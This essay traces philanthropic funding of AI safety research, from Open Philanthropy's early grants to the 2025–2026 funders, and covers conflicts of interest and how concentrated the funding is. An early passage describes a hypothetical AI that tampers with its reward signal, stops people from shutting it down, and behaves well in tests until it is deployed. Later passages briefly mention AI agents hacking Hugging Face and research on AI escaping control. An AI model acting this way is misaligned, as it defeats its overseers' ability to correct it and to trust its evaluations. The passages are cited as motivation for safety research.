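Karnofsky thought it at least 10% likely that "transformative" AI, which would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, would arrive within 20 years. If early research is useful only in that case, then at 10% the problem has to matter ten times as much as one that is certain to arise for the same grant to be equally worthwhile. Karnofsky considered the stakes high enough to make up for those odds. But he called the 10% figure only moderately robust, and was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%, at which the problem would have to matter a hundred times as much.

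Open Philanthropy found neglectedness easier to establish. Musk was the only comparable private donor it knew of, and he had turned his attention to OpenAI, the research company he had helped found as a non-profit in 2015.

Karnofsky's main doubt had long been about tractability. He thought AI would change so much before it became dangerous that present-day research would be useless. He changed his mind partly because that argument is weaker if transformative AI comes within 20 years, and partly because technical advisers had shown him problems that people could already study. One concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to maximise a reward signal. A program playing a video game can only raise its score by playing better, but a much more capable one with access to the outside world might tamper with the device that reports its reward and then prevent anyone from switching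 it off. It might behave perfectly in tests because it had no opportunity to tamper until people put it to use. Researchers could look for a way to make the program pursue the intended goal rather than the signal.

The programme also used these criteria to choose what to leave to others. Karnofsky gave catastrophic accidents and misuse priority over unemployment and inequality because he expected economic harm to be more gradual, less extreme and more likely to attract attention from others. He also thought government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful at that stage, and worried that people paid to discuss misuse would have a reason to seek publicity and so bring regulation closer. The 2015 report had included a guess that technical research was particularly unlikely to have this effect, which gave the programme another reason to prefer computer scientists to campaigners.

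Karnofsky acknowledged that his staff might be in an "echo chamber" with their advisers and the effective altruism movement. They asked 35 AI researchers whom they didn't know well for conversations, and held 25. Most of those researchers had thought little about the risks but seemed broadly supportive. This was a sensible check, although several prominent people whom the staff expected to be highly sceptical declined to talk. The method also left a lot to personal judgement. Millions of dollars in funding followed Karnofsky's change of mind about AI, and he wrote in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (2016) that his organisation deliberately gave major weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers.

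### The main grants

Open Philanthropy made its first large AI grant in 2016, giving $5.5 million to launch the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. This brought its giving on the subject to around $7.5 million, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an Inside Philanthropy article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. Karnofsky had said he wanted leading AI researchers to take leading roles in thinking about the risks, and few were better known than Russell. A university centre could also train doctoral students who would later teach elsewhere, as Ford had hoped in 1973 that its centres would do.

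Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research. Staff were not convinced that MIRI's approach was better than other work on AI safety, and found the technical quality of its research hard to judge. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* records a much larger grant the next year. A wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum by Leo (2022) puts Open Philanthropy's total support for MIRI by June 2022 at almost $15 million, about nine times what either Thiel or Tallinn had given. A funder determined to impose its own taste would probably have stopped funding MIRI. But Open Philanthropy's grants also made MIRI much more dependent on one donor's continued support.

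| Year | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | FLI's grants competition | $1,186,000 |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 |
| 2016 | CHAI, Berkeley | $5.5 million |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2018 | FHI, Oxford | up to £13.3 million |

FHI received the grant three years after its funding from Martin's school ended. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) calls it the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. The grant provided £6 million immediately, with more available as the institute hired staff.

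Two later efforts followed the plan that Karnofsky had set out in 2016. He had wanted fellowships so that more people would understand both machine learning and its risks, and Open Philanthropy began funding doctoral students in AI in 2018. He had also wanted institutions with strong policy expertise to study what governments should do. In 2019 Open Philanthropy became the founding funder of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. Like Ford and Carnegie, Open Philanthropy chose people whom officials would listen to, and CSET studied questions that they already recognised, such as competition with China.

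### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

Unlike the others, the OpenAI grant went to an organisation trying to build advanced AI. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy replied with a larger proposal. It would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years in general support, and Karnofsky would join the board and help oversee safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy (2017) said that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on anything the money would buy. It expected organisations at the front of AI research to have far more influence than groups that only studied risk, especially if transformative AI came early, and it counted only OpenAI and DeepMind as clearly at the front. A partnership with one of them might encourage safety research inside it, make such research more respectable elsewhere and help the funder get to know top researchers.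 Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's initial emphasis on distributing AI widely, because it thought that some breakthroughs might need to stay secret to prevent misuse or accidents.

The announcement disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure let readers judge the risk of favouritism but didn't remove it. Two of the people best able to advise Open Philanthropy on OpenAI's importance worked for OpenAI, although Open Philanthropy's staff also consulted other laboratories and safety groups.

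Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. This is plausible, since those grants had totaled about $7.5 million by the previous October. He argued that the approval of the leading funder of AI safety was more valuable to OpenAI than the money. If he was right, the grant strengthened OpenAI's claim to be a safety project while also paying for work on more capable AI.

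Open Philanthropy planned to judge the partnership by whether it changed what OpenAI did, but nobody has given a clear public answer. A later comment in the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* says Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and warns that a board member's influence is very hard to establish. The commenter also rejects the idea that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant. This seems right, because OpenAI had other large sources of money. But that other money weakens the case for the grant's benefits as well as for its harms, because an organisation that doesn't need a donor's money has less reason to follow the donor's advice.

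Ford's loan to RAND helped researchers leave an aircraft manufacturer, while Open Philanthropy's money brought a funder of safety research closer to a developer, OpenAI. Both arrangements gave access to the people making important decisions. Open Philanthropy also gained a stake in OpenAI's reputation, which could make it awkward to pay for research critical of OpenAI.

### Lessons from other fields

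Open Philanthropy also studied how earlier donors had built fields. The 2015 report had raised the question of whether funding models from nuclear weapons policy would work for AI. Open Philanthropy lists a case study by Paul Rubinson on philanthropy's role in nuclear nonproliferation, in addition to the reviews of Pugwash and the Nunn–Lugar Act. The broadest study was *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* by Luke Muehlhauser, who had led MIRI before joining Open Philanthropy's staff. He chose cases partly because they resembled AI risk research as it looked in mid-2016.

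Muehlhauser's main conclusion was that donors had already tried most of the obvious ways to build an academic field, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and new centres, and that these often worked. In bioethics, he estimated that funders had spent $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. Much of it paid for two institutes where philosophers and theologians could study medical ethics full-time. American doctors had neglected the subject, so when courts and government commissions needed experts, they turned to the bioethicists. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% required one in medical ethics or bioethics. Muehlhauser thought the funders had also been lucky.

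Cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (a proposal to build things atom by atom with tiny machines) were cautionary examples. Advocates of both had sought popular attention before doing much technical work and had disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, who then tried to keep them out. Muehlhauser admitted that the two fields might have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful. But the warning was consistent with Karnofsky's view that alarming press coverage would turn machine-learning researchers against safety work, and with the decision to back people like Russell.

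Free-market economics was a more ambiguous model. Its supporters had spent decades developing ideas before the crises of the 1970s gave them an opening, and that approach seems suited to a technology that might be 20 years away. However, Muehlhauser thought the most important reason for their success might be that their policies benefited large companies and the rich, who could afford to promote them. A field without such backers might not be able to copy the strategy. He also described a 1980 report, prepared for one foundation, that criticised conservative legal strategy. It convinced many conservative donors to stop funding the activities it criticised and to support groups that followed its advice, such as the Federalist Society, which organises debates and conferences for conservative law students and lawyers.

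Open Philanthropy's grants look much like his list of obvious methods, but the study can't have been the original reason for them. The grants to CHAI and OpenAI came before he published it in 2017, though its staff had been looking for historical cases since 2016. At most, the history made the staff more confident in a plan they already had.

The study also had limits as a guide, because a funder could learn much more from it about how to enlarge a field than about how to notice that it had enlarged the wrong one. Muehlhauser called most of the cases impressionistic, and all except cryonics and nanotechnology were successes. If many fields received workshops and fellowships and then disappeared, few people would have written their histories. He measured success mainly by a field's growth and influence, and took no position on whether bioethics had improved medicine.

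### FTX

For a few months in 2022, Open Philanthropy seemed to have a rival. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supported effective altruism and had promised to give away most of his fortune. His trading firm, Alameda Research, had already given MIRI $132,226, nearly all of it before May 2021. In February 2022 the FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund, which listed AI among its main interests. The fund moved much faster than older foundations. It took open applications and gave outside experts budgets from which they could recommend grants. Applicants whom Open Philanthropy had turned down could now apply to the Future Fund, and the outside experts might support ideas that the fund's staff would have missed.

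The Future Fund's grants depended on FTX. In early November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their money from the company, which could not repay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Many grantees had hired people or left jobs because they had been promised grants that never arrived. Those who had already been paid could not be sure the money was safe to spend, because in a bankruptcy the people recovering assets for creditors can sometimes demand that recipients return earlier payments. An endowed foundation can also leave a field suddenly, but it doesn't usually ask for old grants back.

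Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost FTX money. It now had more people to support, while Moskovitz's shares in Facebook's parent company had fallen sharply that year. Some researchers who had briefly had two large funders to apply to again had only one.

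## 2023–2026: AI companies' wealth, governments and older foundations enter

Open Philanthropy kept growing after the collapse of FTX. In 2025, the year it became Coefficient Giving, it made about $400 million in public grants for AI safety. By the end of 2026, OpenAI's foundation had begun making grants, and Anthropic's founders and staff had promised to give away far more than the field had ever received. The British government and several older foundations had also started programmes.

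### The funders in 2025 and 2026

| Funder | AI safety grants, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | What it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Technical safety, policy and training, mostly through grantees its staff find |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Projects it recommends to rich donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, AI's effects on young people |
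| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Preventing misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between them |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Reducing extinction risk, including by restricting AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research |

Most of these figures are estimates from public grant lists and announcements. Coefficient's total for 2025 leaves out unpublished grants. Longview's figure for 2026 is twice the increase in the first half of the year, when the total on its website rose from $89 million to $266 million. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give $1 billion across all its programmes in 2026, and the $250 million is a guess at the share for AI safety.

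The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, who had supported the Singularity Institute. His priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, certificates for data centres and off-switches. Groups that want governments to slow AI down therefore have a sympathetic funder, but its budget is about 3% of Coefficient's expected budget. People with small projects can seek funding through Manifund, an open platform. It made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000, while Coefficient made 226, averaging about $1.8 million.

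Coefficient has more money than its staff can easily give away. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal from May 2026, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. That is twice what MacArthur used to give the whole nuclear field each year.

The appeal also describes how Coefficient's staff now spend more time creating grantees. They identify a gap, recruit someone to found an organisation to fill it, and help the founder start quickly. They wanted, for example, a credible scorecard of AI companies, more outside auditors, and technology for checking whether countries keep an agreement on AI. They closed a call for proposals to make time for this. This approach gives a funder much more control over the agenda than choosing among applications, because its staff pick the question before the researcher. It may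 also produce work that nobody would have proposed, and the staff say they had received no good applications for many of these gaps.

One commenter, who had sometimes helped allocate Tallinn's money, doubted that a lack of staff was the real obstacle. He could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. A Coefficient employee replied that good groups may still lack money because they want other donors, Coefficient has not had time to review them again, or the extra work would fall below its standard.

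### Shares in OpenAI and Anthropic

The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, and can appoint the company's board, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). It lists three programmes, on life sciences, AI resilience and civil society. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the resilience work. Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy when it made its $30 million grant to OpenAI, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026.

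The foundation's planned $1 billion is less than 1% of its stake in OpenAI. Under the 5% payout rule for American private foundations, investments of that size would require spending about $6.5 billion a year. The foundation could therefore become a much larger funder than Coefficient if it sold or borrowed against its shares. But its wealth depends on OpenAI's value, so a study that led regulators to restrict OpenAI's products could cost the foundation far more than the grant that funded it.

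Anthropic chose a different structure, committing 5% of its shares in October 2026 to a Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic listed its shares in November at a market value of $1.5 trillion, which would make 5% worth about $75 billion.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity, so the minimum spending rule for private foundations does not apply to it. Anthropic says this form lets it switch between kinds of giving, and that none of the shares will fund lobbying or political donations. It mentions large gifts to non-profits, direct payments to particular groups, and help for workers displaced by AI. Anthropic's AI safety research will stay inside the company because it also has commercial value.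 The fund may therefore do a lot of good without adding much to independent research on AI risk.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledge has roughly tripled in value in 2026 because the company's value rose. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated it at $37.8 billion in March, and Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) put it at $112 billion at the listing price.

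*Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's stock market filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, with no fixed dates or recipients. The founders would lose little of their control over Anthropic by giving. A special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and a founder can give away up to 98% of the Class A stock he or she owned when the company listed and still help decide how to cast those votes. However, a separate trust can appoint a majority of the board.

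Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees also plan to give. Olson reports that about half take part in the company's donation-matching scheme, and that the company matched some early employees' donations three to one. Most of this money will come later, because many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the leading AI companies could add $37 billion a year to American philanthropy. She assumed that donors would give away 10% of about $370 billion each year, a faster rate than is usual among the very rich. Most of the money would probably go to causes other than AI, such as global health and animal welfare. But 3% of the $37 billion would be about $1.1 billion, slightly more than Coefficient expects to spend on AI in 2026.

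Some of the new donors may give their money to Coefficient, which has advised outside donors for years. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, urges them to build up other funders. He thinks only the AI companies' co-founders, the OpenAI Foundation and the trust that can appoint most of Anthropic's directors could match the resources of Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient's grants. Lewars runs an advisory service for donors and acknowledges that he would benefit if they took his advice.

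### Who can check an AI company?

Anthropic's safety rules show how easily the new money could create conflicts of interest. Fortune (2025) reported that Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. According to Transformer, he led the revision of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models. The February 2026 version recommends that independent bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic review its safety claims. Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits best placed to do such reviews.

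Some of those non-profits have policies on such gifts. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and from people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from the companies' employees. A rule like METR's protects independence but rules out part of the largest new source of money. It also leaves room for influence through intermediaries, because METR might never know if an employee gave to a general fund that then supported it.

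Coefficient's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. Pollard reports that in 2025 they moved their stake to a non-profit they have not named, so that they would not profit personally. This removes the most obvious motive for favouring Anthropic, but their giving is still partly tied to the company, because the non-profit will have more to give if Anthropic does well. Outsiders also can't tell whether the non-profit funds AI safety.

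Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A refusal alone is weak evidence of this. Coefficient's staff may think that a campaign to halt AI development will fail. Karnofsky also distrusted publicity and early regulation in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. He now argues for steps that make companies safer without slowing them down. This view suits Anthropic, but it also follows from his earlier ones. Shared beliefs could lead to the same grants as a financial interest would, so the accusation is hard to prove or dismiss.

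In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to analyse the breach. One was Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to escape it. Coefficient had helped Redwood get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

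OpenAI could not easily have found equally expert investigators with no support from anyone in the industry. Redwood's funder had donors who had invested in a rival of OpenAI, so if Redwood wanted to please them, it had more reason to be hard on OpenAI than lenient. The more immediate risk is that OpenAI chose the investigators and could decide whether to invite them back. Philanthropic money reduces that risk because Redwood does not need OpenAI's fees to survive.

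Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, made roughly this argument to Smith, saying that Redwood and similar groups clearly would not exist without philanthropy, that government moves more slowly, and that companies should not regulate themselves. He also rejected the idea that Coefficient is "the Anthropic Foundation". Its record partly supports him, because it was funding AI safety as Open Philanthropy before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

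Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that even if every donor behaves well, the amount of outside scrutiny of AI companies will depend on those companies' value. If their share prices fell, donors would have less money and might cut their grants just as the struggling companies were cutting their own safety work. The damage would still be milder than after FTX collapsed. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity group SecureBio, told Transformer that creditors could not reclaim gifts that employees had made from legitimately earned shares.

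### Research questions from companies

Companies also influence research through much smaller grants. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for adapting models. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists questions about open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, including whether training can improve a model's skill at defending computers more than its skill at attacking them. The company suggests training a model on defensive tasks, then measuring how much both skills improve.

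The company had just released two open-weight models, so it has an interest in research that makes such releases safer. It also invites negative results, including proofs that lasting safeguards are impossible. But the credits cover only computing on Tinker. A researcher can use them to study how a model changes with further training, but not to pay a lawyer or interview the victims of an attack. The form of the grant therefore narrows the research, regardless of the listed questions.

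Anthropic has set a larger agenda for research on work. In June 2026 it promised $200 million to help workers displaced by AI, starting with studies of the problems the technology creates. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) wanted governments to research AI's benefits and harms instead of leaving that to the companies. Governments and companies can both do this research, but Anthropic's researchers have a head start and much better data on how people use its products.

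### RAND and the fellows in Washington

Jason Matheny, the first director of Georgetown's CSET, became president of RAND in 2022. Politico reported in December 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year, and that RAND staff had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required companies to report to the government when they trained very powerful models.

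Two months earlier, Politico had described a network of fellows working on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funded, had placed many of them. Critics feared the fellows would turn Congress's attention from present harms, such as biased software, to speculative catastrophes. Some also thought the licensing rules that people in these circles favoured would protect the leading AI companies from competition. Open Philanthropy replied that it played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows.

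The reply is relevant but incomplete, because a funder can influence who becomes a fellow by picking an organisation that will look for people with the right expertise. Ford's and MacArthur's fellowships worked the same way, and some of their fellows later held high office. Berger is open about this purpose, and told Smith that the experts whom philanthropy supports are "the kinds of people who could then get hired by the regulators". The method fits Parmar's account, though members of Congress also had good reason to want help, since few of their staff understood AI. The influence also had limits, as President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

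Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that the funder's grants to RAND and the Center for a New American Security supported technical work on security. The researchers studied how to build controls into AI chips and how thieves might steal a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Officials could take both subjects seriously without believing in runaway superintelligence. Like CSET's work on China, the research gave them a familiar reason to take an interest, much as the danger of surprise attack had given Eisenhower's officials a reason to study arms control.

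Coefficient also accepts that a donor's identity matters more in policy than in most charity. A conservative think tank gains credibility from conservative donors, as a group working on European law does from European donors. Some conservative groups may not suit Good Ventures. Many of Coefficient's best grantees want no single funder to provide half or more of their money, so each dollar they raise elsewhere lets them take about one more from Good Ventures. A group that can't raise money elsewhere must stay small or appear to be controlled by Coefficient.

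### The White House attacks effective altruism

The criticism became a political campaign in mid-September 2026, when senior figures in the Trump administration turned on effective altruism, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reports that within days the administration was presenting effective altruists as enemies in a series of pro-AI memes. The Department of War posted that it stood for "Americanism, not effective altruism". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Trump's allies also made Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the face of AI "doomerism".

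Effective altruism also has critics on the left. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026) argues that the movement's excesses are far worse than the doomerism Trump complains about. Amodei now denies any link to the movement, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2026) defends the movement with its record on poverty. He says its donors have directed $1.4 billion, through the charity evaluator GiveWell, to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. These figures are a good response to a White House memo that accused the movement of "putting shrimp over families", but they don't address the complaint that a few donors have too much influence over AI policy. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy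 to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes critics who call the campaign against the movement a distraction from the public's own growing concern about AI.

Berger, interviewed shortly before the campaign began, conceded that the label had "a lot of baggage" and said that many of his staff came from outside the movement. He defended unpopular causes, arguing that philanthropy should pay for things that have a strong ethical case but lack the support of either a majority of voters or a market. Reich's discovery argument for foundations is similar. The Ford Foundation had turned to safer causes when it came under political attack in the 1950s. By the autumn of 2026, Coefficient had not retreated from AI in a comparable way, and it was planning to spend more.

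### A British government fund

Governments had mostly ignored AI alignment when Open Philanthropy began funding it. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. In February 2026 the British government put the total at £27 million and announced the first 60 projects.

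The fund invites work from cryptographers, economists, cognitive scientists and specialists in computational complexity, whom the field had rarely reached, as well as from machine-learning researchers. A complexity theorist might ask, for example, whether a person with limited time can check the work of a much more capable machine by having two machines argue about it. The question resembles MIRI's old puzzle about trusting a successor, but researchers can now test parts of it on real systems.

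Philanthropy influenced this agenda before the government adopted it. Coefficient says that the institute now does research of the kind that Redwood pioneered, and that national safety institutes use tests of biological and hacking abilities that were developed with Coefficient's support. The government fund is therefore not a wholly separate source of ideas. It also includes some company money, although a public body at least has to answer to ministers and Parliament for its choices. The fund is small, at about $35 million over several years. Berger says that the government institutes have struggled to keep staff.

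### Humanity AI

The older foundations took up different questions. In October 2025, ten of them, including MacArthur, Ford, Mellon, Packard and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years. It focuses on democracy, education, the humanities and culture, work and the economy, and security. It aims to give ordinary people more say in how AI develops.

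Humanity AI's members worry more about who owns AI systems than about those systems escaping control. A researcher with their money might study whether shift-scheduling software weakens workers' bargaining power, or how artists should be paid when companies train models on their work. In 2016, Karnofsky had left economic harms to other funders. Humanity AI suggests he was right to expect others to fund this work, though they took almost a decade to do so on this scale.

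The coalition's $100 million a year is about a tenth of what Coefficient expects to spend on AI in 2026, and the ten foundations might have spent some of it on these subjects anyway. Their fortunes come mainly from older businesses such as cars, insurance and computer hardware, so they have less at stake in the success of OpenAI or Anthropic, even if their investments now include AI shares. MacArthur left nuclear research partly for lack of progress towards its goals, but in joining the coalition it has entered a field where success will be at least as hard to measure.

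### Unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese

Private donors have also revived track-two diplomacy for AI. In 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security with the Berggruen Institute, funded by the investor Nicolas Berggruen, and the Minderoo Foundation, funded by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest. The participants, mostly former officials, officers and policy scholars, discussed subjects such as putting certain targets off limits to AI-enabled weapons.

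The International Dialogues on AI Safety are closer to Pugwash. Leading computer scientists, including Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, first met in England in October 2023. In Beijing the following March, they proposed limits for all AI systems, such as a ban on copying themselves without human approval, and cited Cold War scientific cooperation as a precedent. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, organises the series, and the Berggruen Institute was a partner in a later meeting in Venice. Russell's centre at Berkeley had started with $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, so grants made to build a research field also helped prepare an American side for these talks.

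AI companies take part in such diplomacy as well. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023, at talks convened by the Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation. Missile makers, by contrast, did not send their own delegates to Pugwash in the 1950s. AI companies' staff know what their systems can do, and the companies could carry out some safety measures without a treaty. But the companies compete with Chinese ones and would be subject to any limits they helped to propose.

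## How concentrated the funding is, and what concentration does to research

In 2026 an AI risk researcher can approach about ten funders, but one of them, Coefficient Giving, expects to give more than all the others together. If it turns a researcher down, the others may not be able to afford the work. Nuclear researchers around 2009 had far less money to compete for, but they could apply to several large foundations.

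### Measuring concentration

Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). For a research field, the index is the sum of the squares of each funder's percentage share of total funding. A single funder gives an index of 10,000, while ten equal funders give 1,000 (10 × 10²). Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same index. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the American antitrust agencies treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

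According to the estimates used for the earlier table, the funders listed there and a few smaller ones gave about $554 million in AI safety grants in 2025 and expect to give about $1.78 billion in 2026.

| Funder | Share, 2025 | Squared | Expected share, 2026 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 72.2% | 5,213 | 56.2% | 3,156 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 10.8% | 117 | 19.7% | 387 |
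| OpenAI Foundation | 0% | 0 | 14.0% | 197 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 6.3% | 40 | 1.7% | 3 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 5.4% | 29 | 5.6% | 32 |
| Others (each squared separately) | 5.2% | 8 | 2.8% | 3 |
| HHI | | about 5,400 | | about 3,800 |

The 2025 index is equivalent to having about 1.8 funders of equal size, and the 2026 index to having about 2.6. Growth at Longview and the OpenAI Foundation accounts for most of the change, and the figures for both are rough. If the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2026, the index would be about 4,800, equivalent to 2.1 equal funders.

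Some of these funders share donors. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to give $20 million in 2026, started partly with money from Moskovitz and Tallinn, the donors behind Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Counting by donor would therefore raise the index a little and remove some double counting. But an applicant still benefits somewhat from a separate set of judges, even if the money comes from the same people.

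Unpublished grants are a larger problem. If Coefficient gave another $100 million to AI safety in 2025 without listing it, the index for that year would be about 6,000.

The index also leaves out governments and AI companies' own research. This makes sense for showing who can pay an independent researcher, since a company's safety team doesn't give grants, but it is a serious omission for judging whether anyone studies a subject at all.

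For nuclear research, the best breakdown by foundation dates from well before MacArthur left the field. Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Grantmaking by U.S. Foundations, 2008–2009* (2010) lists 43 foundations that gave $75.6 million over two years to control and eliminate weapons, mainly nuclear ones. MacArthur and Carnegie each gave 21%, Ploughshares 13%, Ford 9%, and Hewlett and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation about 8% each. The concentration index for these grants is about 1,300, equivalent to 7.7 funders of equal size. The list excludes governments, individual donors and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's own grants.

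Ford and Hewlett then left the field. For 2014 to 2020, Toma gives only the total and MacArthur's share, and describes Carnegie as another of the largest funders. If Carnegie matched MacArthur's $15 million a year and five smaller donors split the remaining $17 million equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be about 2,300, the same as if a little over four funders gave equal amounts.

Toma's total of $47 million a year looks reasonable for the later part of this period. Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2019) gives $48.1 million for nuclear issues in 2017. Foundation Center and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2016) gives $29.8 million for 2013, so either the annual amounts vary a lot or the two editions classified grants differently. MacArthur's share is less certain. The foundation put it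 at around 45%, which alone would add 2,025 to the concentration index. Even so, nuclear funding was probably much less concentrated than AI safety funding was in 2025.

The HHI measures how funding is divided among funders, not the total amount. If Longview's planned $10 million a year replaced MacArthur's $15 million and other funders' giving stayed the same, the nuclear index would fall slightly, from about 2,300 to 2,200, even though the field would have less money.

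Large and small foundations also paid for different things. In 2008 and 2009 the three largest peace and security funders (MacArthur, Carnegie and Smith Richardson) spent 69% of their money on policy analysis and research, according to the Peace and Security Funders Group. The other 88 foundations spent about 30% of theirs on it. Public education attracted 59 of the 91 foundations, more than any other subject, but received 9% of the money. The field's spending mostly reflected the preferences of the few foundations with large budgets.

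### Selection without persuasion

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a case in medicine where companies changed the accepted view by choosing whom to fund. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard looked at whether patients died, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks.

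Drug companies funded two researchers, Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle noticed possible deadly side effects and began stricter tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published a lot and became influential. His way of measuring success gradually became the default, even among researchers who took no company money. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death, and by one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people or more. Morganroth had held the same views before he worked with the companies, so they did not need to corrupt him.

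Holman and Bruner then built a simulation in which money can't affect anyone's judgement. Twenty researchers choose between giving patients a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, and giving them nothing, which succeeds 50% of the time. Each researcher tests the option that looks better and learns from their own and their colleagues' results. Because their methods differ, some researchers will overestimate the drug. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the methods of someone already in the field. Newcomers are more likely to copy researchers who run more trials.

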